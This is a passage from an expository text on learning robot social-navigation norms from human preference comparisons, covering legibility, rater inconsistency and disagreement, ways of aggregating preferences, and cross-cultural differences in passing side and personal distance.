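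People also object to abrupt signals. Sudden changes of direction were the most common complaint in the restaurant study, with 89 mentions, and 88 comments recommended a direct path to make intent clear. A gentle early drift to one side would probably annoy fewer people than a late swerve, even if both gave the same clearance.

Exaggerated motion can also bring the robot too close to a third person. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a scene, the program moved the path closer to it than people would expect, to distinguish the two goals. If the obstacle were someone reading a notice on the corridor wall, the robot would be making its intentions clear to an oncoming pedestrian by crowding the person at the notice. The reward therefore needs to include a minimum clearance from everyone, as well as a limit on the length of the detour.

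### A rater who knows the ending

Hindsight is a serious problem for comparisons. Suppose a rater watches complete clips of the straight path and the detour to (4, 1) and then says which is better. By then she knows that both robots reach the same goal. If she judges the detour with that goal in mind, she sees only a longer route, and she has judged predictability rather than legibility without noticing.

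The predictability formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with negative path length as the reward. A rater who followed it would prefer the straight path to the 0.11 m detour in 53% of comparisons, and to the 0.94 m detour in 72%. A robot trained on the rater's answers would learn to drive straight, even if that confused someone who didn't know its goal.

Asking "Which was clearer?" at least directs the rater to the right quality, but she still has to reconstruct how unsure she was before she knew the answer, and people seem to do this poorly. In the tea study, participants recognised the cup faster with legible movements but did not rate them significantly higher for legibility than the predictable ones. They also tended to rate the legible movements as more predictable, apparently because they assumed that whatever had been easy to work with was what they had expected. Their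 scores for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.91.

Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they had been "quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The answers did not differ significantly between the five robots, even though the encounters unfolded very differently. The wording may be partly responsible, since everyone knew the robot was heading to the other end of the hallway. It would have been better to ask whether participants could tell which side the robot would take, although they would still have answered from memory.

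The third way is to pause the clip before the outcome is obvious and ask the rater, "Where is it going?" Her answer is either right or wrong, and hindsight can't affect it because she hasn't seen the ending. The researcher has to vary the goals at random, because a rater who recognises a path from an earlier clip already knows where it ends. Taylor and colleagues got more detail by having participants move a slider between the two tables throughout the clip, which played only while they held the slider. The researchers could then see when people became sure and when they changed their minds.

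Paused clips require many answers. If 61% of people guess correctly after half of the straight path and 70% after half of the detour, a study needs roughly 450 people per path for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a slider, about 80 people per path would be enough if their estimates averaged 0.61 and 0.70 and typically differed from those averages by 0.2.

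Engineers need fewer answers if they fit a model of the observer instead of testing every path separately. With two goals, the probability of each answer follows the same S-shaped curve as in a comparison of trajectories, but the rater chooses between goals. Goyal and colleagues divide the costs in this curve by a number λ, which is higher when people pay less attention. The detour in the example raises the probability of the true goal from 0.71 to 0.84 if λ is 0.5, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 if λ is 2. A few hundred answers about many different clips could be enough to estimate λ, and the robot could then calculate the legibility of paths that nobody has rated. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns the observer model itself from data, so engineers don't have to write it by hand.

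### What to ask for this norm

The four conditions for learning a norm from comparisons apply unusually here, because the experimenter has to hide the goal and the end of the clip to make the difference visible. The camera should also show what the pedestrian would see, since the overhead view common in surveys reveals a sideways drift that may be hard to notice head-on.

Legibility is difficult to isolate because a robot that moves aside early also leaves more room. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their two adaptive robots both signalled a side and accommodated the person. A cleaner comparison would show two robots that pass on the same side, with the same clearance and travel time, where one moves aside when it is 4 m from the person and the other when it is 1.5 m away.

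The reward model must also be able to represent the difference. A reward built from clearance, travel time and smoothness has no input for what the observer believes at each moment. It could learn a rough substitute, such as how early the robot moves to one side. But if its list of possible goals contains only destinations, it will make the same mistake as the worst-rated robot in the hallway.

The remaining condition is that answers reflect what people expect of each other. An advantage of paused clips is that the rater who likes the left can say where a robot is going as accurately as anyone else, because the question doesn't ask for her taste. But her answer doesn't show whether she thinks the robot is obliged to signal to her, or how long a detour she would accept for a signal. Those are preferences, which no model of her beliefs can determine.

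Asking people which movement they prefer is therefore a reasonable way to decide how much legibility is worth, but the wrong way to find out whether a movement is legible. It works best with people who needed to know what the robot was about to do. After the tea task, in which participants had to guess the cup to do their part, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible movement, although it was less direct. An online study could imitate this by pausing each clip, having the rater choose a side, and then playing the rest so that she sees whether she would have stepped into the robot's way. She would say which robot she would rather meet only after seeing both clips.

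## When raters disagree

Fitting a reward model to pooled answers assumes that one rater gave them all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, conflicting answers mean that this rater is wavering between two similar options. People do waver from one day to the next, but a person may also change her answer because she sees the clip on a different display. Two people may disagree because they want different things or because they stand in different relations to the robot, for example if one is waiting for its delivery and the other is in its way. Engineers need to know which cause is responsible, because collecting more answers only helps against wavering.

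### The same person on another day

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot replies after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. They were more consistent when they had first found one reply much better (74%) than when they had found it slightly better (59%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses whether some answers express a preference at all, and mentions an annotator who gave the same chatbot reply 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another.

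If a rater picks her favourite with probability q each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.8 this is 0.68, so a rater who picks her favourite four times out of five still contradicts herself in about a third of repeated questions. The majority of five such answers matches her taste 94% of the time, but collecting them costs more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares people's ratings of text and audio, found that moderately reliable audio ratings take three to four raters per item and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating.

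### The same person in front of another display

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested whether the display changes people's preferences. They showed 31 people pairs of simulated drives past a person who stood still. Each participant judged 25 pairs three times, in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's position, which gave 2,325 answers. The researchers drew each participant's pairs from a pool of 500 made with *EnQuery*, so both drives in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. They randomised the order of displays and pairs, and participants could not replay a clip.

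Participants gave the same answer in 69.2% of pairs between virtual reality and the overhead video, 68.6% between virtual reality and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two videos. The disagreement on the remaining third may come from inconsistent raters rather than the display. Nobody judged a pair twice on the same display, and a rater with q = 0.8 would reach 68% even if the display made no difference. The three figures are also nearly equal, although virtual reality and first-person video share a viewpoint. De Heuvel and colleagues reported considerable variation between participants, with standard deviations of 9.6 to 14.2 percentage points, but chance alone would produce about 9 with 25 pairs per participant.

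There are some signs of a real effect. Where a participant's choice differed between displays, she tended to prefer shorter and straighter drives on the screen, sometimes closer to the person, and wider curves in virtual reality. The researchers ran no significance tests on this because they had not controlled how the two drives in a pair differed. They then fitted a reward to the answers from each display and trained a policy on it, giving the learned reward a weight of 0.2 and the original task reward 0.8. Over 1,000 simulated drives, the policies behaved as follows:

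| Answers used for training | Smallest distance to the person | Travel time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 9.6 s | 4.9 m |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 9.7 s | 4.9 m |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 11.0 s | 5.4 m |
| None | 1.25 m | 9.8 s | 4.9 m |

Training on the overhead answers brought the robot closer to the person than training without preferences, while training on the virtual reality answers moved it further away. The two distances differ by only 13 cm, in a range where Neggers and colleagues' walkers hardly noticed another ten centimetres. The researchers report one policy per display, so some of the difference may also come from chance in training.

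Participants felt more confident about their answers in virtual reality, and about nine in ten ranked it first for future use. Those answers may still be wrong, since nobody in the study met a real robot. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality, and another in which such differences shrank over time. Newcomers to virtual reality may therefore ask for more room than they need. De Heuvel and colleagues sensibly advise engineers to keep to one display, but a single display can bias every answer in the same direction.

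### Different wishes and different positions

People also disagree when they see the same picture. Three of Manso and colleagues' raters scored 200 drawings twice. Each rater's two sets of scores agreed with a kappa above 0.75, but the kappa between raters was only 0.61 to 0.71. Two of Bachiller and colleagues' four raters also agreed only moderately with each other, although both were consistent with themselves. Inconsistency in each person's own scores can't explain why people agree less with others than with themselves.

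In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), 24 people used a handheld controller in virtual reality to draw the paths they wanted a robot to take around them. One participant drew smooth curves that stayed in view, while another sent the robot along the wall, further away. The shapes of the paths varied a great deal, but the preferred minimum distance was fairly consistent, averaging 1.1 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. People can be more divided over distance when they approach a robot themselves. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 60% of participants were comfortable at an ordinary social distance, while the other 40% moved as close as people normally let only intimates come.

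A rater's viewpoint also affects the ratings. In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged the same robot paths from above, as the nearest pedestrian (passed at 0.95 m) and as the farthest (passed at 2.53 m). On a seven-point scale, disturbance ratings for the two paths without added gestures averaged 2.7 from the nearest position, 2.1 from the farthest and 2.4 from above. The same people gave all these ratings, so differences in taste between raters can't explain the gaps.

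A distant viewer may even miss a collision. In one run for *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a robot touched a participant's foot at a blind corner. An outside observer would hardly have noticed the contact, but the participant's ratings were clearly negative.

People's purposes also differ. When a robot saves time by brushing past a bystander, the café customer it is serving benefits but the bystander doesn't. According to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), people who happen to share a space with a robot differ from its users in what they expect and accept, yet researchers mostly study the users.

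### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 raters compare a wide pass with a direct one, and 60 always choose the wide pass while 40 always choose the direct one. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives the wide pass a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. It would give the same lead if every rater chose the wide pass 60% of the time. In both cases, a robot that maximises the reward passes wide every time. This bothers hardly anybody if all the raters have only a slight preference, but if they are divided, 40 people never get the pass they want.

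The robot could instead pass wide in 60% of encounters and pass directly in the rest. This would spread the disappointment more evenly, but people would get their preferred pass only 52% of the time instead of 60%, and they would find the robot harder to predict.

Engineers can easily tell the two populations apart by asking every rater the same question twice and recording who gave which answer. None of the divided raters will change their answer, but about 48 of the 100 slightly leaning raters will. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that nobody can identify the groups from unlabelled data with one answer per person, and they describe the pooled reward as that of a "mythical" user. They also prove that when each person gives only one answer, no method can guarantee the best achievable average satisfaction, and that the pooled fit has a worse guarantee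 than some voting rules.

With more than two options, the pooled reward can favor an option over the one most raters prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average share of the votes against each alternative. Suppose raters also see a robot that stops, and every pair comes up equally often. The 60 raters like the wide pass best, then the direct one, then stopping. The other 40 like the direct pass best, then stopping, then the wide one. The wide pass gets 60% of the votes against each alternative, so its average is 60%. The direct pass gets 40% against the wide one and 100% against stopping, so its average is 70%. The robot will therefore pass directly, even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer the wide pass.

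This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 40 actually preferred the wide pass to stopping, honest answers would raise the wide pass's average to 80%, and it would win. By pretending to prefer stopping, they get the direct pass instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic answers among the expected failures of pooled preference learning, along with dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities.

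Votes also don't show how much each person minds. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly pleases most users and badly harms the few who depend on the grant. A robot that learns corridor norms from votes might similarly harm the few people who cannot step aside.

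### Noise or a minority

Engineers often deal with disagreement by dropping raters, and there is a good case for it. If a fifth of raters click at random, a preference that 90% of careful people share shows up as 82%, and the gap in learned reward between the two options falls from 2.2 to 1.5. When the engineer adds this weakened reward to one for reaching the goal, the robot gives people's wishes too little weight. Some participants also have aims other than answering the question. *Look Further* excluded one of its 42 participants for taking a clearly provocative stance towards the robot.

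But a minority with different needs can look like noise. If an engineer drops the 40 raters who disagree with the majority in the 60 to 40 example, the remaining 60 agree perfectly, and the reward model predicts every answer they give. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used a test to remove raters who strayed from the group's average. Such a test could also remove a wheelchair user who always prefers the pass that leaves her room to turn.

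Agrawal and colleagues found that anxiety about encounters with robots accounted for 39% of the variation in how sociable participants found their robot. An engineer who discarded the lowest scores as outliers would therefore tend to exclude the people most anxious around robots.

Testing raters for self-contradiction can also mislead, because careful people will contradict themselves when two clips look alike to them. Many participants in *Look Further* barely felt a difference between the robot's behaviours. The repeated questions should therefore use clips that differ obviously. It also helps to check whether the odd raters agree with each other. Two people who click at random agree on about half their answers, while any two of the 40 agree on all of them.

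### A reward for each person or group

If people want different things, engineers can learn a separate reward for each person. In the drawing study, de Heuvel and colleagues trained a controller for each participant from about 20 minutes of drawing. Participants found their own controller more comfortable than two standard planners. However, they always saw it last, and nobody tried a controller trained on someone else's drawings. The result therefore doesn't show that the paths had to match each person's own drawings, since participants may have liked any paths drawn by a human.

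Comparisons take somewhat longer. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) personalised a robot arm that fed people, using 200 answers from each of eight participants. Each participant gave ten answers after watching the arm itself and 190 after watching videos. Participants were more satisfied with the personalised policy than with the original. At ten seconds each, 200 answers would take about 33 minutes, which is reasonable for someone a robot feeds every day but not for someone who passes it once.

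Grouping similar people reduces the number of answers each has to give. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assign each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's answers, then refit each group's reward and repeat. They tested this on simulated walking machines with 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. Using three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction than one pooled reward or one reward per user, and the least satisfied 30% of users also did better. The advantage largely held when they corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

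No real people took part, and the scripted users fit the method's assumptions better than real ones might. Every extra policy needs its own safety checks, which is why Kim and colleagues keep the number small. In a corridor, the robot would also have to know which group a stranger belongs to, and it could easily get this wrong if it had to judge by appearance.

Individual rewards also don't determine what the robot should do when it meets two people with opposite wishes at once. The method in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) chooses between users' preferences by weighing the arguments they give, but passers-by have no time to give arguments.

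### Learning how far people disagree

With distributional preference learning, engineers keep a single model but have it estimate a range of scores for each trajectory. Suppose the 60 and the 40 could score three passes out of 10:

| Pass | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

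Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate the last two columns from comparisons alone, without knowing who gave which answer. In one version of their method, every trajectory has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. A single pair can't separate the two quantities, because a 60% share fits a small lead with little disagreement as well as a large lead with a lot. With many pairs, a divisive clip stands out because it sometimes loses to poor clips and sometimes beats good ones. The other version of the method doesn't assume a bell curve and gives each of several fixed scores its own probability.

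The engineer can then look at the clips that divide people and try to work out why. She can also make the robot cautious by having it maximise a score near the low end of the range instead of the average. In the table, the least satisfied fifth of people give the wide pass 2, the middle pass 6 and the direct pass 3. The cautious robot therefore takes the middle pass, which has an average score only 0.2 points below the highest.

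Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain. With the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness answers, 0.77 for the harmlessness answers, and 0.53 for the two combined. An engineer could run the same check on pooled answers from customers and bystanders. The researchers also tested prompts that trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward gave the harmful reply the higher score for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for a cautious reward based on the version with fixed scores. The cautious reward's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary one.

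The method needs answers about many different pairs, which is a drawback when answers are sparse. It can identify the behaviour that divides people, but not which people are unhappy. If every way of passing upsets somebody, a very cautious robot may stop moving.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward for each group of raters, then train one policy to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. They prove that a single reward pooled across all raters misrepresents a group more when the group makes up a smaller share of the raters or has more distinctive preferences. In one experiment, most raters wanted a language model to write positive text and a minority wanted it to be concise. The pooled reward led the model to write very positive text that did not reflect the minority's preference.

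In the table, this rule also picks the middle pass, where the lower of the two group scores is 6. But it gives a small group with extreme demands a lot of power. If two raters in 100 were content only when the robot stayed still, the rule would keep it still. Engineers therefore have to decide which groups deserve this protection, and they can't learn that from the comparisons.

Comparisons alone also can't identify the worst-off group, because they reveal only the differences in reward between clips for each group. The engineer needs a reference point common to all groups, and could get one by asking everybody which clips are unacceptable.

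### Asking the person in the corridor

A robot could avoid much of this by finding out what the person in front of it wants. In the 60 to 40 example, always passing wide gives 60% of people their preferred pass. Asking or reading a gesture is better only if the robot understands people correctly more than 60% of the time, by a large enough margin to make up for the interruption. This may work with someone waiting by a lift, but a system like Sethuraman and colleagues' would be too slow for a corridor.

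The robot also shouldn't always do what the person wants. She can reasonably ask for more room if nobody else is near. But if she asks the robot to let her through before someone who arrived first, she is asking it to break a norm and make that person wait.

### Whose answers should count

If an engineer collects 400 answers from customers and 100 from bystanders, the customers will decide most questions just because they were easier to reach. She would do better to fit a reward for each role and see where they differ. Customers can say how long they will wait for coffee, and operators know where robots get stuck. But questions about what people in a corridor expect of each other have to go to the people who use it, including those who never asked for a robot. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), which involved people with mobility disabilities in designing such robots, notes that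 even incidental encounters change how non-users behave.

Researchers sometimes ask distant viewers, who are cheap to recruit, to answer on behalf of others. For *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), people earned three dollars for watching 20 overhead clips and guessing how competent the robot had seemed to the person following it. Such guesses may reveal widely shared expectations, but viewers can miss things, as the touched foot shows. One person's taste is no substitute either, as Keselman and colleagues found when they surveyed people about their tuner's choices.

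Counting votes also works poorly when a robot's behavior affects some people much more than others. If having the robot pass at a wider distance is slightly more pleasant for most people but forces a wheelchair user to reverse, her answer should count for more than one vote in 100. How much more is an ethical question that can't be settled by fitting a model to the comparisons.

### A split vote and the missing norm

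A norm can exist even when raters split 60 to 40, because they may have given their own preferences. If the engineer instead asks them which pass most people in the building expect, and rewards them for matching the most common answer as Krupka and Weber did, 95 of the 100 might say "wide". The building would then probably have a norm of passing wide, even though 40 people would prefer the direct pass.

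Raters may also disagree because the norm permits both options. Perhaps everyone expects the robot to stay at least half a metre away, and it does so in both passes. Their disagreement then doesn't show whether they share that limit. The engineer can check this by adding a closer pass and letting raters mark clips as unacceptable.

Raters may also disagree because they follow different norms. Bicchieri ties norms to populations, so if nurses expect a hospital robot to pass directly and visitors expect it to pass wide, each group can have its own norm. Missing context in the clip can produce the same split, for example if some raters imagined an urgent delivery and others a routine one. Asking raters who they are and what they assumed would separate these cases.

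If people's guesses about what others prefer are as divided as their own preferences, and the split doesn't vary by group or circumstance, there is probably no norm on this point in that corridor. Neither pass would then break a norm, so the engineer can choose between them on other grounds, such as how much each one bothers the people who dislike it.

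## Differences between cultures

Raters in one building may disagree because they want different things, but raters may also disagree between countries even when those within each country agree.

Social norms can differ between places in two ways. A convention such as the passing side *flips*, because people keep either left or right and no position in between is useful. A quantity such as clearance *shifts*, because people in one place want somewhat more of it than people in another. An engineer with answers from several places needs to combine them differently in the two cases.

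### Eight sites in five countries

*ACME*, the collection of robot drives that Marpally and colleagues released in July 2026, allows the most direct comparison. Besides the 29.35 hours of robot data, it contains 43.5 hours of overhead footage of pedestrians, which seven of the eight teams filmed:

| Site | Robot | Robot data | Overhead tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | four-legged, 0.4 m tall | 6.54 h | 10.01 h |
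| Miraikan science museum, Japan | suitcase robot | 7.53 h | 12.39 h |
| Keio University, Japan | suitcase robot | 1.35 h | 3.84 h |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | suitcase robot | 1.56 h | 2.65 h |
| University of Michigan, US | service robot | 3.20 h | 5.10 h |
| George Mason University, US | wheeled rover | 3.45 h | 2.30 h |
| University of Bonn, Germany | four-legged | 2.43 h | 7.27 h |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | service robot, 1.33 m tall | 3.29 h | none |

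People steered all the robots. Most operators stayed as far away as they safely could, so that pedestrians would think the robot was driving itself, but a suitcase robot has a person holding its handle. The overhead recordings contain about 72,000 pedestrian paths, 81% of them from Singapore and Japan. There is no overhead footage from Spain, so the findings about pedestrians cover only four countries.

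### Which side people keep to

Marpally and colleagues recorded the relative positions of every two moving pedestrians who came within 4 m of each other, measured at their closest point. In Germany and the United States, people mostly passed on the right, both in open spaces in Bonn and Michigan and in corridors at all three American sites. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, people tended to pass on the left in open spaces and wide corridors, but less clearly in narrow corridors. Crowding may be one reason, since people in dense crowds often follow each other in lanes instead of choosing a side for each encounter.

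The researchers observe that the passing side tends to match the side on which people drive, but an engineer could not rely on the traffic code to find the norm. Four countries would all match by chance one time in sixteen, and there are counterexamples. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) mentions parts of Great Britain where pedestrians keep right although cars keep left. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) reports the same of a crowd in London. South Koreans drive on the right, but the same work says that pedestrians in Korea keep left.

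Both works explain the passing side as a convention that people learn from repeated encounters. At first, pedestrians dodge left or right equally often. Each successful dodge makes them more likely to choose that side again. If 55% of people happen to keep right, keeping right works in 55% of encounters and keeping left in only 45%, so pedestrians become more likely to keep right. Chance can therefore lead two regions to settle on opposite sides, and neither side is better in itself.

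Even an established convention has many exceptions. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Go left or right?*, had people walk across a circle to the opposite point, and around 70% preferred the right. At that rate, someone who always keeps right would choose the same side as 70% of the people they meet, while two people picked at random would choose the same side only 58% of the time. Handedness, gender and height made no significant difference. Most participants chose their side at the beginning, so a robot that shows its side late may do so after the pedestrian has already chosen.

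*Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) describes a corridor experiment in Japan in which 17 to 20 of 32 pedestrians (53% to 63%) went left around a box, depending on which box was used. That bias could easily be chance. But pedestrians gain nothing by following a convention when they walk around a box, because they don't have to coordinate with it. The 2009 crowd study found a much stronger bias when people had to adjust to each other. An engineer who wants to learn the passing side from comparisons should therefore show raters a robot meeting a walking person.

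### How far apart people want to be

In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) asked 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries about their preferred distance from other people, not robots. They recruited participants through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls, and tried not to rely on students. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come for a conversation to remain comfortable, if the other were a stranger, an acquaintance or someone close to them.

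The average distance people preferred to keep from a stranger ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. People in warmer countries preferred to stand closer, by 0.82 cm per degree, or about 16 cm over 20 degrees. Women preferred to stand nearly 4 cm farther away than men did.

Sorokowska and colleagues give 135.1 cm as the overall average distance for strangers, which is hard to reconcile with country averages between 80 and 140 cm. The number is probably not an average of people's answers, because it matches the intercept in their regression table, which is the model's prediction when every predictor is zero. A robot that used it as the worldwide norm would keep too far away from people almost everywhere.

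The order of countries also depends on who is approaching. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers, but MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) notes that they were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. The study also measured preferences on paper, for conversation with another person, whereas a robot in a corridor usually only needs to get past.

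*ACME* shows how people actually move around each other. In open spaces, the average distance to someone in front was similar at all the sites, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. People kept less distance to the side in corridors than in open spaces. Japan and Singapore were not among the 42 countries in the drawing study, so their stated and actual distances cannot be compared. The measure may hide differences, because it counts everyone who came within 4 m, including people with plenty of room and no reason to think about distance.

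### Experiments with robots

Few researchers have compared cultures using robots, and their samples are small. In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) tested 12 Arab and 12 German participants with Nao, a 56 cm tall humanoid robot. Each participant placed one robot next to another as if the two were talking, and joined the conversation in a separate task.

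| Distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots when a person joined | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the person and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

Only the last difference was significant. Participants seem to have applied their own custom to themselves but not to the robots.

In a second experiment, the robots walked up to the participants, nearly all of whom had taken part in the first, and stopped at 65 or 85 cm. Half of each group preferred the closer robots and half the more distant ones. About half of the participants had not noticed any difference in distance, and two Germans thought the robots, which spoke gibberish, were planning to attack them. Among those who noticed the difference, five of six Arabs preferred 65 cm and four of seven Germans preferred 85 cm. These preferences are in the expected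 direction, but the sample is far too small to establish whether the groups differ.

Joosse and colleagues surveyed people in China, the United States and Argentina for *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*. The approaches Chinese participants considered appropriate were closer than those Americans considered appropriate, and Argentinians answered much like Americans. In the drawing study, Argentinians had let strangers come closer than participants from any other country did. Countries may therefore rank differently when a robot approaches than when a person does, though the two studies also differed in their questions and samples.

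Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, raise the possibility that the acceptability of physical contact depends on culture. They imagine a robot from the United States, where strangers avoid touching, in an Israeli crowd, where a light touch is not unusual. People would keep coming closer than the robot expected, and it might not get through. A robot designed for Israel could seem aggressive in America. Forbidding all contact for safety would prevent that aggressive behavior, but the robot might still get stuck in the Israeli crowd.

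### What else differs between the sites

The sites in *ACME* differ in more than country. Seven sites are university campuses and the eighth is a museum, where visitors walk slowly and stop to look at exhibits. All the Bonn recordings and many of the Singapore ones were made outdoors, and people walked faster at both sites. The Japanese and Singaporean sites were more crowded than the American and German ones. The robots ranged from a low robot dog to a machine as tall as a child.

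Similar distances are as hard to interpret as different ones. If people in Tokyo and Bonn keep the same distance in front, they may want the same distance, or people in Tokyo may want more but be unable to keep it in the crowd. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in sideways distance to culture, because one "wide corridor" may be wider than another. The evidence is stronger for the passing side, which was the same at all three American sites despite their different buildings and robots. Distances would also need to be compared within a country. If two sites in one country differ as much as two sites in different countries, the country probably explains little.

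Differences in robot speech between sites can be mistaken for cultural differences. The robots in Singapore and Spain had three phrases: "Excuse me", "Please give way" and "Attention, robot here". Remote operators used the first two when people blocked the way or the robot had to pass close by. They used the third to warn people at blind corners or people looking at their phones. The low robot in Singapore gave this warning in a wider range of situations than the 1.33 m robot in Spain, probably because people overlooked it more easily.

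"Excuse me" was much rarer at the two Japanese sites, but this may not reflect Japanese reserve. There, the person holding the suitcase said the words herself. Pedestrians responded mainly to her, and she was good at steering through crowds. She apologised, often from a distance, when she thought she had disturbed someone, for instance by making people change course or cutting between people who were interacting. Those apologies are useful evidence of what the operators considered a breach, but a poor guide to how often a robot driving alone in Japan should speak.

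Less is known about yielding than about the other two norms. Marpally and colleagues labelled 306 drives through doorways or lifts and 864 through narrow corridors, but their analysis of pedestrians covers speed, side and distance, not who went first. It is therefore unknown whether people in Singapore and Michigan have different ideas about who should wait at a door. If they do, they might follow different rules, such as "whoever arrives first" and "people before robots", or they might differ in how long a wait they consider reasonable. Legibility depends on place at least indirectly, because a robot that passes people on the locally customary side needs to signal less.

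### Why the average suits nobody

Averaging fails most obviously for conventions such as which side to keep to. If half the answers come from people who keep left and half from people who keep right, the pooled reward scores both sides equally. The robot then takes the shorter side, which is wrong in about half its encounters. Unequal amounts of data don't help. If an engineer collected answers in the same proportions as *ACME*'s pedestrian paths, about four in five would come from countries that keep left, and the robot would keep left in Michigan too.

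Averaging distances is less harmful but still causes problems. If people in one building want 0.7 m and people in another want 1.1 m, a robot that keeps 0.9 m makes needless detours in the first building and crowds people in the second. Both errors are 0.2 m, but crowding is worse because comfort levels off with distance.

A difference of twenty centimetres can matter to a lot of people. If the distances that Eresha and colleagues measured follow a bell curve, a robot standing at 65 cm would be closer than 52% of the Arab participants and 78% of the German participants would have chosen. A robot standing at the midpoint of the two averages would still be too close for most of the Germans.

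### Adjusting to a place with five answers

An engineer doesn't have to start from nothing in every building. Suppose earlier studies suggest that people want 1.0 m on average, and that the averages of different places typically differ from this by 0.2 m. Five people in the new building then give distances that average 0.7 m, and individuals there typically differ from each other by 0.3 m. The best estimate weights each source by one over the square of its spread, and counts the local source five times:

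(1.0 / 0.2² + 5 · 0.7 / 0.3²) / (1 / 0.2² + 5 / 0.3²) = 0.79 m

The general estimate gets a weight of 25 and the five people together about 56. With the same local average, the estimate depends on the number of people as follows:

| Local people asked | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 0.20 m |
| 1 | 0.91 m | 0.17 m |
| 5 | 0.79 m | 0.11 m |
| 20 | 0.73 m | 0.06 m |

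Five people are enough to move the estimate most of the way, provided that they state or show a distance instead of answering comparisons.

The spread of the general estimate should measure how much *places* differ, as the 0.2 m does. If the engineer instead used the uncertainty of a worldwide average based on thousands of answers, perhaps 0.01 m, the five local people's answers would move the estimate only to 0.998 m, and the robot would in effect ignore them. This mistake is easy to make with a large pooled dataset. To measure how much places differ, the engineer needs answers from several places, which ten roboticists, like FAPL's raters, can't provide.

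The passing side needs a different calculation because there are only two possibilities. Suppose the engineer considers left and right equally likely, and each local person names the true custom with a probability of 0.7, the share who kept right in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. If all five say "left", the probability that people there keep left is 98.6%. With four against one it is 93%, and with three against two only 70%. In that last case, the engineer should ask more people or watch twenty pedestrians pass each other, rather than have the robot drive slightly left of centre.

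### Countries are not cultures

Nationality is a poor stand-in for culture, though many researchers compare countries because it is easy to record. A national rule can fail even for the side on which pedestrians pass each other, since they keep right in only some parts of Great Britain. Most countries in the drawing study had a single site, so a national average often describes only the people researchers could recruit in one city. Sorokowska and colleagues note that contact norms vary widely between countries on the same continent, and the same may well be true of regions within a country.

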